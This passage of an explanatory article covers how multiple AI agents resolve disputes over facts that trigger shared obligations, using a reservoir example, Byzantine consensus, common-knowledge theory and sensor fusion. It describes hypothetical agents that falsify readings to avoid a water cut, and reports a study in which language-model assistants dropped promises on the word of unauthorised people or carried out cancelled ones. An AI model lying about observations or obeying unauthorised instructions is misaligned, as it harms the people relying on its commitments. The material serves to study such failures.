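# Disagreement between AI agents about the facts that trigger shared obligations

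## Obligations that depend on a disputed fact

A conditional obligation is a duty that binds only if a stated event occurs. For example, an insurer must pay if the house burns down, and water users must draw less if their reservoir falls below a set level. AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, can make similar agreements, often with agents that work for other owners. Each agent has its own sensors, data feeds and messages, so two agents can have different evidence about whether the event has occurred. They must settle that question before they can apply the rule, and some of them may be mistaken, deceived or lying.

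Human institutions usually let an authority settle a disputed fact. Seven US states and Mexico rely on the Colorado River, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. In August 2026, federal officials announced that California, Nevada and Arizona would together use 1.25 million acre-feet less water in each of the next two years, and that larger cuts were possible depending on conditions, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Federal officials announce water cuts as Colorado River supplies continue to plunge* (2026). AI agents with no such authority have to establish the facts themselves.

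### The conditional commitment

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact, has a standard notation for these obligations. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

to mean that the debtor commits to the creditor that if the antecedent holds, the consequent will hold. In their running example a bookseller, Bookie, commits to Alice that if she pays $12 he will deliver a book. The antecedent, here the payment, is the trigger: the condition whose truth makes the obligation binding. Once Alice pays, the commitment becomes "detached", which means that the condition drops away and Bookie simply owes her the book. He discharges the commitment by delivering. A commitment that detaches but never discharges indicates a violation, as Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, puts it.

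Triggers often have deadlines, so a trigger can be a claim about when something happened as well as whether it did. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) describes a purchase in which the customer must pay within ten time units of the quote and the merchant commits to ship within five units of the payment. If the customer pays late, the commitment expires and the merchant owes nothing. If the merchant ships late, he has violated the commitment.

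Current systems built on language models use the same structure. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to coordinate teams of such agents through commitment records, each with an activation condition and a completion criterion. The agent that accepts a task must do the agreed work once the activation condition holds. The agent that delegated the task keeps the record and checks the evidence before changing it. This works because one agent is responsible for updating the record, but in a group of equals no agent has that role.

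Without a record-keeper, each participant works from a local picture of who owes what, according to *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015). These pictures can differ. Suppose Alice has promised Bob to meet him at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob sees a clear sky and concludes that she must come, but Alice is in a basement and doesn't know the sky is clear. Chopra and Singh call two agents aligned when the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor believes the debtor owes, so Alice and Bob are not aligned. Chopra and Singh's remedy is to require the creditor to tell the debtor that the trigger has come true. They prove that this requirement, together with rules for offers and cancellations, keeps the parties aligned even when messages arrive late or out of order.

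The proof concerns whether the two agents draw matching conclusions, not whether Bob saw the sky correctly. If he mistook haze for blue, or lied because he wanted company, his message would lead them to agree on something false.

### The shared reservoir

Suppose seven agents, A to G, draw water from one reservoir for seven different owners. They have agreed that if the level is below 40.0 m, each must cut its withdrawals by 20% for a month. Agent A's commitment to agent B is then C(A, B, level below 40.0 m, A cuts by 20% for a month). Each agent makes the same commitment to each of the other six, so 42 commitments depend on one trigger. Singh suggests a more compact form for teams, in which each member commits to the group as a whole, reducing the total to seven. Each commitment covers only the agent's own cut, which is consistent with what Burgess (2026) calls a fundamental tenet in *Quantitative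 Promise Theory*, that no agent may promise anything on another's behalf.

The true level is 39.9 m, so the trigger condition is met and all seven agents should cut. None of them knows the true level. Each has a sensor with an error of at most 0.3 m and sends the others one number.

| Agent | Reported level (m) | Side of the 40.0 m line | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.70 | below | honest |
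| B | 39.80 | below | honest |
| C | 39.90 | below | honest |
| D | 39.95 | below | honest |
| E | 40.10 | above | honest |
| F | 40.60 | above | wants no cut |
| G | 40.60 | above | wants no cut |

Agent E is the difficult case. Its sensor is working within tolerance and it reports exactly what it read, yet its number falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Agent C happens to have the exact level but cannot know that. F and G have made up a figure that no working sensor could show at a true level of 39.9 m. The other agents, however, see only the seven reported numbers and not the last column of the table.

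### From the water to the valve

Closing a valve in response to the state of the reservoir takes five steps: observe, report, combine, decide and act. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the same sequence using generals camped around an enemy city. Each general observes the enemy and sends his observation to the others by messenger, and they all use the same method to combine the reports into a plan. Sensor networks use a similar sequence, but with a central point that combines the reports. In *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013), scattered sensors observe a phenomenon, compress their observations into a few symbols and send these to a "fusion center", which draws the conclusion.

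Each step can lose something that the next cannot restore. If the reservoir agents report only "below" or "not below", A's 39.70 and D's 39.95 become identical votes, and nobody can tell afterwards that D's figure was close to the threshold. A sound verdict also has no effect on an agent that never receives it, or that receives it and keeps pumping.

Disagreement can enter this chain from four sources. Telling them apart matters because a cure for one often does nothing for another.

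Different measurements are the most innocent source of disagreement. Agents A to E measured the same water with imperfect sensors and got five different numbers. Better sensors, or more of them, reduce this kind of disagreement.

More measurement cannot settle a disagreement about what a rule's words mean. Two agents may accept every figure in a log and still disagree because one takes "level" to mean the surface at the dam at noon and the other takes it to mean the day's average. Chopra and Singh likewise distinguish agents who assign incompatible meanings to a message from agents who make incompatible observations. Careful drafting prevents some of these disputes. For the rest, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that high-value agreements name their arbitrators and evidentiary standards in advance, so that a party can contest an exploited agreement, "though only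 at human speed".

Agents whose records are all accurate can still disagree about timing. Lamport and colleagues point out that two processors reading a clock while it advances may get different times, even though neither the clock nor the processors are faulty. Messages that cross can cause similar disputes. Suppose Bookie cancels his offer to sell Alice a book while her payment is on its way. Alice holds that she paid in time and he owes her the book, while Bookie holds that she paid too late. Chopra and Singh find no fundamental reason to prefer either side, so the parties have to agree which event takes priority. Their theory also relies on conditions that stay true once they become true. "The level is below 40.0 m" doesn't qualify, because it may be true at dawn and false after rain. "The level was below 40.0 m at noon on 1 June" does, because it specifies a time. Writing the time into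 a trigger takes little effort and removes one source of dispute.

The last source of disagreement is false reports, which F and G supply. A liar can also make false claims about the obligation itself instead of the measurements. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in scripted workplace chats in which an agent had made a promise to a colleague. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped the promise when anyone directly told them they were released, whether or not that person had the right to release them. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. The chats were synthetic and only in English, but an agent that behaves this way can be manipulated however accurate its sensor is.

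The four sources can look alike from outside. F's 40.60 might be a lie, a reading from a broken gauge, yesterday's figure, or an accurate measurement from a different zero mark.

### False, missed and split triggers

If the agents get the fact wrong or fail to agree on it, one of three errors follows. In a false trigger, they act on the obligation although its condition is false. In a missed trigger, they do not act on it although the condition is true. In a split trigger, some agents act on it and others do not.

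False and missed triggers differ in whom they harm and when. Suppose each agent normally draws 100 units of water a month, so that a full cut leaves 140 units in the reservoir. A false trigger immediately deprives the owners of those 140 units. They may be able to draw the water later, but that won't save a crop that has already died. A missed trigger does no harm at first, but the reservoir ends the month 140 units lower than it would have with the cut, and everyone shares the loss. If the level sinks below the intake pipes, the damage may be far greater than a month of restraint would have caused.

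If each agent acts on the number it reported, the result is a split trigger. A, B, C and D cut, while E, F and G carry on. The reservoir keeps 80 units, a little over half the intended protection, and the owners of A to D bear the whole burden. The split also damages trust. E believes that it complied, but A to D see three agents that did not cut, and they cannot tell E's honest mistake from the fraud of F and G by looking at E's conduct.

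In the formal notation, a missed trigger is a violation in Singh's sense, because the commitment detached and nobody discharged it, but a false trigger is not, because an agent that cuts when it need not has broken no promise. Systems that look only for violations will therefore overlook false triggers. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020), for example, shows how a creditor can watch a debtor's actions and detect that it has given up on what it promised. The method detected abandonment in nearly all the cases tested, but it does not determine whether the debtor owed the action in the first place, which is what the reservoir agents disagree about.

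### Honest and Byzantine agents

An honest agent follows the procedure and reports what it observed or concluded. It can still be wrong, as E is. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including lying and telling different agents different things. The name comes from Lamport and colleagues' problem about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors. The term covers malfunction as well as malice, because a procedure that withstands arbitrary behaviour does so whatever the cause. By convention, n is the number of agents and f is the largest number that the designers assume to be Byzantine. In the reservoir example, n is 7, and f must be at least 2 to cover F and G.

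*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses "Byzantine" more broadly, counting weak but honest agents as faulty and labeling them "non-adversarial Byzantine". By that definition, E might belong with F and G. The narrower usage is more helpful for disputes about facts, because a group that treats every mistaken member as a traitor will soon have no members left.

A quorum is the number of matching reports or votes that a procedure needs to accept a verdict. If the seven agents vote according to their reported levels, the procedure accepts "below 40.0 m" with a quorum of four but reaches no verdict with a quorum of five. For a yes-or-no trigger, lowering the quorum for "below" reduces missed triggers but increases false ones.

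Computer scientists judge such procedures by three properties: agreement, termination and validity. Agreement means that all honest agents reach the same decision. Termination means that every honest agent eventually decides. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) explains that these two are not enough, because a procedure can satisfy both by always giving a predetermined answer. For example, seven agents that declare "not below" every month without looking at a sensor meet both requirements. Validity excludes this by requiring the decision to bear a stated relation to the honest agents' inputs or to the facts. One common version, strong validity, requires that if all honest agents propose the same value, they can decide only that value.

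Ensuring that a verdict follows from the agents' inputs is weaker than ensuring that it matches the facts. Lamport and colleagues warn that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, in which case their procedure guarantees only that every processor uses the same value. To act together, agents may also need common knowledge of the verdict, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

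Asking language-model agents to agree does not ensure that they achieve these properties. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of four, eight or sixteen agents different starting numbers and up to 50 rounds to converge on one of them. A run ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. With no Byzantine agents present, and no reason for any agent to prefer one number to another, only 41.6% of runs ended in agreement on a valid number. Most of the other runs failed because the agents ran out of rounds. Both models tested were small, and the larger succeeded in 67.4% of runs against 15.8% for the smaller, so stronger models may do much better. Merely mentioning in the instructions that Byzantine agents might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

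### Four fields of research

Distributed computing, the source of most of this vocabulary, supplies procedures that bring honest agents to one verdict despite f Byzantine ones, along with proofs of when no procedure can. Sensor fusion deals more directly with physical measurement and studies how to get the best estimate from several imperfect instruments. The two fields overlap when some instruments send false reports, as in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), which considers sensors that send yes-or-no decisions to a fusion centre. Judgment aggregation, a field shared by philosophers, economists and computer scientists, studies how a group should combine its members' yes-or-no opinions on connected questions. It becomes relevant when a rule has several conditions, such as a low water level and a dry forecast. Game theory covers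 the agents' motives, which the other three fields mostly assume or ignore. F and G gain from a high reading, much as a bettor gains from one ruling on whether an event took place, and game theorists study what rewards or penalties would make honest reporting their better option.

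## What agents must know about each other before they act

Even if all seven reservoir agents have perfect sensors and each knows that the level is below 40.0 m, they may fail to cut their pumping. An agent that cuts alone gives up a fifth of its owner's water while the others go on pumping, so each may wait until it is sure the others will cut too. Exchanging messages assures them less than one might expect.

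### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the standard version of this difficulty, the coordinated attack problem, in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on two hilltops above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who normally needs an hour for the trip but may get lost or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time. The problem is to determine how long the generals need to arrange the attack.

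Two generals who will attack only together can never agree on a time if their messages might get lost. Suppose the first general sends word to attack at dawn and the message arrives. He doesn't know that it arrived, so the second general sends back an acknowledgement. The second general can't tell whether the acknowledgement got through, and he knows that the first won't move without it. If the first general acknowledges the acknowledgement, he can't tell whether that message arrived either, and the same problem recurs with every further reply.

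The proof works by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. With no messages delivered, the second general knows of no plan, so there can be no joint attack. Now assume that k messages are not enough, and suppose that k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack whether or not he receives it. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Halpern and Moses show that no procedure can guarantee even the much weaker condition that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow.

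### Why acting together requires common knowledge

E(x) means that everyone in the group knows x, E²(x) means that everyone knows that everyone knows x, and so on. Common knowledge of x requires every level. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so the generals can gain only finitely many levels from the finite number of messages delivered in a night.

Halpern and Moses prove that no finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for a coordinated attack. Suppose the generals follow a fixed procedure that never lets one attack alone, and both are now attacking. The first general's action depends only on what he has seen, so he attacks in every situation that looks the same to him. Since the procedure never lets him attack alone, the second general attacks in all of those situations too. The first general therefore knows that both are attacking, and the same reasoning applies to the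 second. So whenever both attack, everyone knows that both attack. Applying this step repeatedly shows that everyone knows that everyone knows it (E²), and so on for every higher level (E³, E⁴, ...), which is common knowledge.

They then show that where any message may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would also have become common knowledge had no message arrived. It follows that Gray's generals never attack, because they do not attack if they hear nothing.

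The theorem allows some facts to become common knowledge without messages. If all agents read the same clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. The reservoir agents could use this by agreeing to cut every August. They would then cut together without exchanging messages, but they would also cut in wet years.

How a message is delivered matters, as well as whether it arrives. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. In the version with two children, each sees mud on the other but cannot see her own forehead, so both already know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father says so aloud and asks whether either can prove that she is muddy. Both say no. Each then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes. When the father asks again, both say yes. If he had instead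 told each child privately that at least one of them was muddy, neither could have worked out that she was muddy herself.

Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026) make a similar distinction for promises in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*. In their example, three friends planning a party can all be jointly committed to coming if they agree in a group chat. If each pair settles it separately, the friends have commitments in pairs but not as a whole group. By the same logic, one post in a channel that all seven reservoir agents are known to read can create a joint commitment among them that 42 private messages cannot.

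### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, which may seem to be the whole problem. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked what happens when the parties merely weigh likely gains against likely losses. Here is a simplified version for two of the reservoir agents. The level is low in fewer than half of all months, and only A can see it. If it is low, the agents' payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

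| | B cuts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **A carries on** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If the level is not low, an agent that cuts loses 3 whatever the other agent does, and an agent that carries on gets 0. Cutting is therefore worthwhile only if an agent thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the level is low and the other agent will also cut.

When the level is low, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 5% chance of being lost. Each agent can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

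If B has received nothing, the level is almost certainly not low, so B carries on. Suppose A has sent one message and had no reply. Either the message was lost, with a chance of 5%, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with a chance of 95% × 5% = 4.75%. The first is slightly more likely, so A gives B less than a 50% chance of having heard. That is below 60%, so A carries on too. B is in the same position after sending one confirmation and hearing no more, because its own message is again more likely to be the one that was lost. The argument repeats at every step, so neither agent ever cuts, however many messages get through.

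Making the network more reliable doesn't help, because the argument works for any chance, however small, that a message is lost. If messages never failed, cutting together would be stable. Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way. He found it hard to imagine a player with 17 messages on the screen still holding back when the possible loss was only slightly larger than the gain.

### Settling for a high probability

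Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition than common knowledge in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. They showed that when p is close to 1, agents can behave almost as they would under common knowledge. In the table above, common 0.8-belief that the level is low is enough for a joint cut. Each agent then sees at most a 20% chance that the level is not low and at most a 20% chance that the other will not cut, so the chance that the level is low and the other cuts is at least the required 60%.

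Coordination fails in the e-mail game because the last belief in the chain always has a probability just below one half, however long the chain is. The agents do better with fewer messages. If they agree that A will cut and send one message whenever the level is low, and that B will cut on receiving it without confirming, A is 95% sure that B will cut. B, once it has the message, is certain that A will. A's expected payoff from cutting is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.75, so it cuts. The result is a split trigger, with A cutting alone, in 5% of the months when the level is low. If A sends two copies that fail independently, that falls to 0.25%. Automatic confirmations do harm in this game because A has a reason to back out when one doesn't arrive.

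### Deadlines and shared clocks

Halpern and Moses show that guaranteed delivery does not make common knowledge attainable if there is no limit on how long messages take to arrive. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) explain in *Common knowledge revisited* why adding a time limit is not enough either. Suppose every message from Alice reaches Bob within one second, and both know this. Alice sends a message without a timestamp. After one second, she knows that Bob has it. But Bob cannot tell whether the message took a full second or no time at all, so he must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that she knows. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge, and the same is true if the limit is a nanosecond.

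A timestamp and a shared clock let two agents gain common knowledge that a message was sent. If Alice writes "sent at noon" and she and the recipient read the same clock, then at one second past noon it is common knowledge that she sent the message. Both agents gain this common knowledge at the same moment, which is the only way a group can acquire it.

Real clocks never agree perfectly, so strictly speaking no practical network reaches even this. Halpern and Moses therefore define a weaker state, ε-common knowledge, in which everyone comes to know the fact within a window of length ε instead of at one instant. They show that it corresponds to actions guaranteed to fall within ε of one another. Some procedures for Byzantine agreement, in which honest agents reach the same verdict even if others lie, achieve exactly this state. For a cut that lasts a month, a window of a few seconds doesn't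 matter. A reservoir agreement can therefore say "if anyone posts a reading below 40.0 m by noon, all cut from one o'clock", provided the channel reliably delivers messages within the hour.

### Buying a smaller chance of a split

Some networks cannot offer such a guarantee. If an opponent can block any message, sending more copies may not help, because the opponent can block them all, but randomness still can help. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a procedure that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published in 1996. The agents are honest and exchange messages in R rounds. The opponent chooses which messages to block but cannot see the agents' random numbers. If any agent starts out against acting, none is allowed to act. If all start out in favour and every message arrives, all must act.

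One agent secretly draws a key, a whole number from 1 to R, and attaches it to its messages. Every agent also tracks its own information level, which starts at 0. It reaches level 1 when it has heard from everyone, directly or through others, and each later level when it learns that all the others have reached the previous one. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that these levels match the nested knowledge described above, so an agent at level 3 knows that everyone knows that everyone knows the starting positions. At the end, an agent acts if it knows the key, knows that all were in favour, and has a level at least as high as the key.

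In an example with two agents and ten rounds, all messages arrive for the first six rounds, so both agents reach level 6. In the seventh round only A's message arrives, which raises B to level 7, and the opponent blocks every message after that. Both agents act if the key is 6 or lower, and neither acts if it is 8 or higher. B acts alone only if the key is exactly 7, which has a one in ten chance. The opponent can always create a gap of one level between the agents, but it has to choose where to put the gap without knowing the key.

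The chance of a split is therefore 1/R, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no procedure can do better under these conditions. The earlier proof gave a slightly weaker lower bound of 1/(R + 1). Their argument arranges possible runs in a sequence, from one in which no message arrives to one in which all do, where some agent cannot tell each run from the next. An agent's probability of acting must rise from 0 to 1 over the R steps of this sequence. No step can be larger than the permitted chance of a split, so that chance must be at least 1/R.

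Reducing the risk of a split to 1% takes 100 rounds, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 1,000. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on how hostile the network is. In a model where at least one message is sure to get through in every round, the lower bound that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove for this risk shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds R, in proportion to 3^−R.

### One debtor and one creditor

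Many obligations don't require agents to act in unison. A merchant who owes a customer a parcel needs to know that he owes it, but it matters little whether the customer knows that he knows. The relevant standard is Chopra and Singh's alignment, which is asymmetric. Harm arises when a creditor counts on a duty that the debtor doesn't know about, but not when a debtor knows of a duty that the creditor hasn't yet heard about. In *Tosca*, King and colleagues extend the standard to the later stages of a commitment. If the creditor concludes that the debtor has violated the commitment, the debtor must be able to conclude the same. If the debtor concludes that it has performed or that the commitment has expired, the creditor must be able to conclude that too.

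In the purchase example, the merchant and the customer are aligned as soon as the merchant sends his quote, even before it arrives, because he already knows what he has promised. When the customer sends the payment, she concludes that he now owes her the goods. He doesn't know this yet, so they are out of alignment until the payment reaches him.

That gap closes by itself, but others do not. Suppose the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money for both sides, but the service doesn't tell the merchant. The customer expects a parcel, the merchant sees no payment, and waiting will not help. King and colleagues' method fixes this by adding a message in which the customer forwards the payment notice to the merchant. Late delivery causes a similar problem when a separate shipper sends the goods straight to the customer. She can see that they arrived too late, but the merchant cannot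 unless someone forwards him the shipping notice.

The method finds such gaps automatically. It breaks each commitment into the events it depends on, checks whether the party that needs to know about an event sends or receives the message that reports it, and adds a forwarding message if not. King and colleagues prove that the agents can then always get back into alignment, whatever has happened so far. The added messages make alignment possible, but nothing forces the agents to send them. The proof assumes that both sides agree on whether a deadline has passed, which in practice requires time limits much longer than the network's delays and clock errors.

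### Checking whether the debtor performed

A creditor that knows what it is owed must still find out whether it got it. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, set out what a monitor can establish when it sees only some of what agents do:

| Rule | Monitor saw the action | Monitor saw everything, and the action was absent | Monitor missed some actions and did not see this one |
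|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to act | fulfilled | violated | unknown |
| Prohibition on acting | violated | fulfilled | unknown |

A monitor that cannot observe everything can prove that an agent fulfilled an obligation but not that it violated one. For prohibitions, it can prove a violation but not compliance.

The wording of a duty affects what anyone can prove about it. Suppose the reservoir agreement forbids each agent to draw more than 80 units in a month. A reading of 81 units on one of agent F's pumps proves a violation, but a reading of 60 doesn't prove compliance if F has a second pump. If the agreement instead requires each agent to shut a particular valve, seeing the valve shut once proves compliance. If the agent owed the duty treats "unknown" as "violated", it may punish an agent that complied, and retaliation after a misread signal can end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

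A monitor can infer some of the actions it did not observe. In Criado and Such's example, three robots move between six offices, a rule forbids them to enter an occupied office, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. One robot starts in office E, and a camera later records it leaving office A. It must have moved from E to A unobserved while another robot was in A, so it broke the rule. A different robot could have gone to only two offices, both occupied, so the monitor can conclude that it broke the rule without knowing which office it entered.

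In simulations with up to 250 robots and cameras on 60% of the corridors, a monitor that relied only on direct observations detected 55% of violations, while one that also used a fast version of this reasoning detected 81%. With cameras on 20% of the corridors, the figures were 11% and 23%. The method is designed never to flag a robot that has committed no violation, because it draws a conclusion only if every possible explanation supports it. This safeguard depends on the monitor knowing exactly which moves are possible. The simulated robots moved at random, and robots trying to avoid the cameras might well be harder to catch.

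### Who may cancel a promise

An agent that receives every message can still lose track of what it owes. The October 2026 experiment in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested this with six language models, each acting as an assistant to a whole team. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises it will. Someone then says that the booking is off. Later an automatic notice announces that the agenda is final, so there is no doubt that the trigger occurred.

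Alice may cancel the promise, and so may anyone she has named to decide for her or anyone the operator's policy allows. A colleague or a software bot may not. The researchers varied who spoke, how directly, how long the assistant had to remember the promise, and whether its instructions stated who may cancel. This gave 1,440 episodes, of which they used 1,080 for the results. An assistant could wrongly carry out a promise after an authorized person had cancelled it, or wrongly drop one because an unauthorized person said to. The table gives percentages of runs, and the first three columns of figures are for assistants whose instructions did not state who may cancel.

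| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise | Dropped a promise on an unauthorised word | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Fully correct, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 18 | 8 | 32, 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 19 | 8 | 36, 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61 | 64 | 25, 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 64 | 31 | 35, 63 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 58 | 36 | 29, 49 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 28 | 17 | 50, 81 |

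Forgetting explains some of the unauthorised drops, and all of Llama's. The smaller Qwen model often acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen model never did that when Alice cancelled directly, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague told it to. When told second-hand that Alice had cancelled, four of the six models checked with her in at most 10% of runs.

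A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a promise mostly stopped the bigger Qwen model and gpt-6.1-sol from accepting cancellations from the wrong people. It did little to stop the smaller models that carried out cancelled promises, and gpt-6-luna made that mistake more often with the policy (49%) than without it (21%).

The researchers also had five of the models keep a written ledger of their promises and update it as messages came in. This cut the smaller Qwen model's rate of carrying out cancelled promises from 67% to 6%. Without the policy, however, the models recorded unauthorised cancellations as real in 42% to 85% of runs and then acted on them. The ledger and the policy worked best together. All five models scored higher with both than with the policy alone, although only gpt-6-luna's gain, from 49% to 83% fully correct, was clearly larger than chance could explain.

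## Combining conflicting measurements

After exchanging readings, the reservoir agents have seven figures for one water level, ranging from 39.70 m to 40.60 m, and they need one answer to apply their rule. The best way to combine the figures depends on why they differ. Averaging works well if the only cause is random measurement error, but two false readings can be enough to push the average past the threshold that triggers their obligation.

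### Averaging honest noise

Suppose first that all the agents are honest and that each reading is the true level plus a random error that is zero on average. The error's standard deviation, σ, is roughly its typical size, and σ² is its variance. The standard way to combine such readings, inverse-variance weighting, gives each reading x a weight of 1/σ²:

estimate = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/σᵢ²)

variance of the estimate = 1 ÷ Σ(1/σᵢ²)

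If each reading is weighted by 1/σ², a gauge with σ = 0.1 m counts four times as much as one with σ = 0.2 m. If the first reads 39.80 m and the second 40.10 m, the estimate is 39.86 m with a standard deviation of 0.09 m, slightly below the first gauge's 0.1 m. If the errors are independent, no other fixed weights give an unbiased estimate with a smaller variance.

Errors in different gauges are often correlated. If each gauge's error has standard deviation σ and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n gauges is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With σ = 0.1 m, the average of seven independent gauges has a standard deviation of 0.038 m. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.076 m, and even a million gauges would only reduce it to 0.071 m. Errors could be correlated if all the gauges stand at one end of the lake and the wind piles up water there. Close agreement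 among the readings doesn't rule out a shared error, because a shared error shifts all the readings together. Language models trained on similar data can share errors too.

### Counting a reading twice

Agents can also create correlation by passing on what they have heard. Suppose A reads 39.70 m and E reads 40.10 m, each with an independent error of σ = 0.1 m. A sends its figure to E, which correctly averages the two to get 39.90 m with σ = 0.071 m. E then sends this average back to A without saying what went into it.

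If A treats the message as new evidence, it gives E's average twice the weight of its own reading and arrives at 39.83 m. A's original reading now makes up two-thirds of the result. Using the formula, A calculates that σ has fallen to 0.058 m. It is actually 0.075 m, so A's new estimate is less accurate than the average it received. If the two keep exchanging estimates like this, after ten messages they will calculate that their error is below 1 cm, although neither has taken a new reading.

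Seven agents can avoid this by attaching the original readings to every message and dropping duplicates. In a large network this may take too much bandwidth, or some agents may not want to reveal their sources. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method for such cases, covariance intersection, in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997). It combines two estimates, a and b, without any knowledge of how their errors are related. Each comes with a covariance matrix, P_a or P_b, which generalises the variance to several quantities at once. The combined estimate c and its covariance matrix P are

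P⁻¹ = ωP_a⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_b⁻¹

c = P(ωP_a⁻¹a + (1 − ω)P_b⁻¹b)

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make P as small as possible. Ordinary weighting for independent errors would add the two inverse matrices in full. Covariance intersection takes a share of each, and the shares add up to one, so it never counts the same information twice. If neither input understates its uncertainty, the result doesn't either, whatever the correlation.

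For a single quantity such as the water level, covariance intersection gets the smallest P by keeping the better of the two estimates. A would replace its own 39.70 m with E's 39.90 m and stay there however often E repeated it. The drawback is that the method gains nothing from a second estimate even when the two are independent. If E had applied it to the two original readings, σ would have stayed at 0.1 m.

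Covariance intersection is more useful when agents estimate several things and are good at different ones. Suppose one agent's estimates have a variance of 1 for the level and 4 for the inflow, in suitable units, while another's have 4 and 1. Covariance intersection gives combined estimates with a variance of 1.6 for both. Treating the agents as independent would halve that to 0.8, but the result would be overconfident if they are not independent.

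Both methods depend on agents reporting their own accuracy honestly. Suppose F sends 40.60 m with a claimed σ of 0.01 m, while the other six report σ = 0.1 m. Inverse-variance weighting gives F 94% of the weight and puts the level at 40.57 m. Covariance intersection uses F's figure alone.

### The mean and the median

If the agents weight all seven readings equally, regardless of claimed accuracy, the mean is 40.09 m and nobody cuts. The five honest readings average 39.89 m, so F and G raised the mean by 20 cm and caused a missed trigger. One dishonest agent could have done the same, because a single extreme reading can shift a mean by any amount.

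The median, the middle reading when all seven are in order, is 39.95 m, so the agents cut. If the two liars, F and G, both report very high figures, the median is the fourth-lowest honest reading, 39.95 m. If both report very low ones, it is the second-lowest, 39.80 m. So F and G could not have prevented this cut with any pair of numbers. In general, if fewer than half the readings are false, the median cannot fall outside the range of the honest ones. Some protocols for Byzantine agreement similarly discard the highest and lowest values before averaging.

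However, the honest readings run from 39.70 m to 40.10 m, so a median within that range can still fall on the wrong side of 40.0 m. If D had read 40.05 m instead of 39.95 m, an error well within its sensor's tolerance, the median would have been 40.05 m and the agents would have missed the trigger. The lies remove the margin that would otherwise keep honest errors like this one from changing the result.

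### Using the sensors' tolerances

Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) describes a method that, unlike the median, accounts for how wrong a working sensor can be. It turns each reading into an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value, so the method finds the points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the range from the lowest to the highest.

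The reservoir sensors have an error of at most 0.3 m, which gives these intervals:

| Agent | Interval (m) |
|---|---|
| A | 39.40 to 40.00 |
| B | 39.50 to 40.10 |
| C | 39.60 to 40.20 |
| D | 39.65 to 40.25 |
| E | 39.80 to 40.40 |
| F, G | 40.30 to 40.90 |

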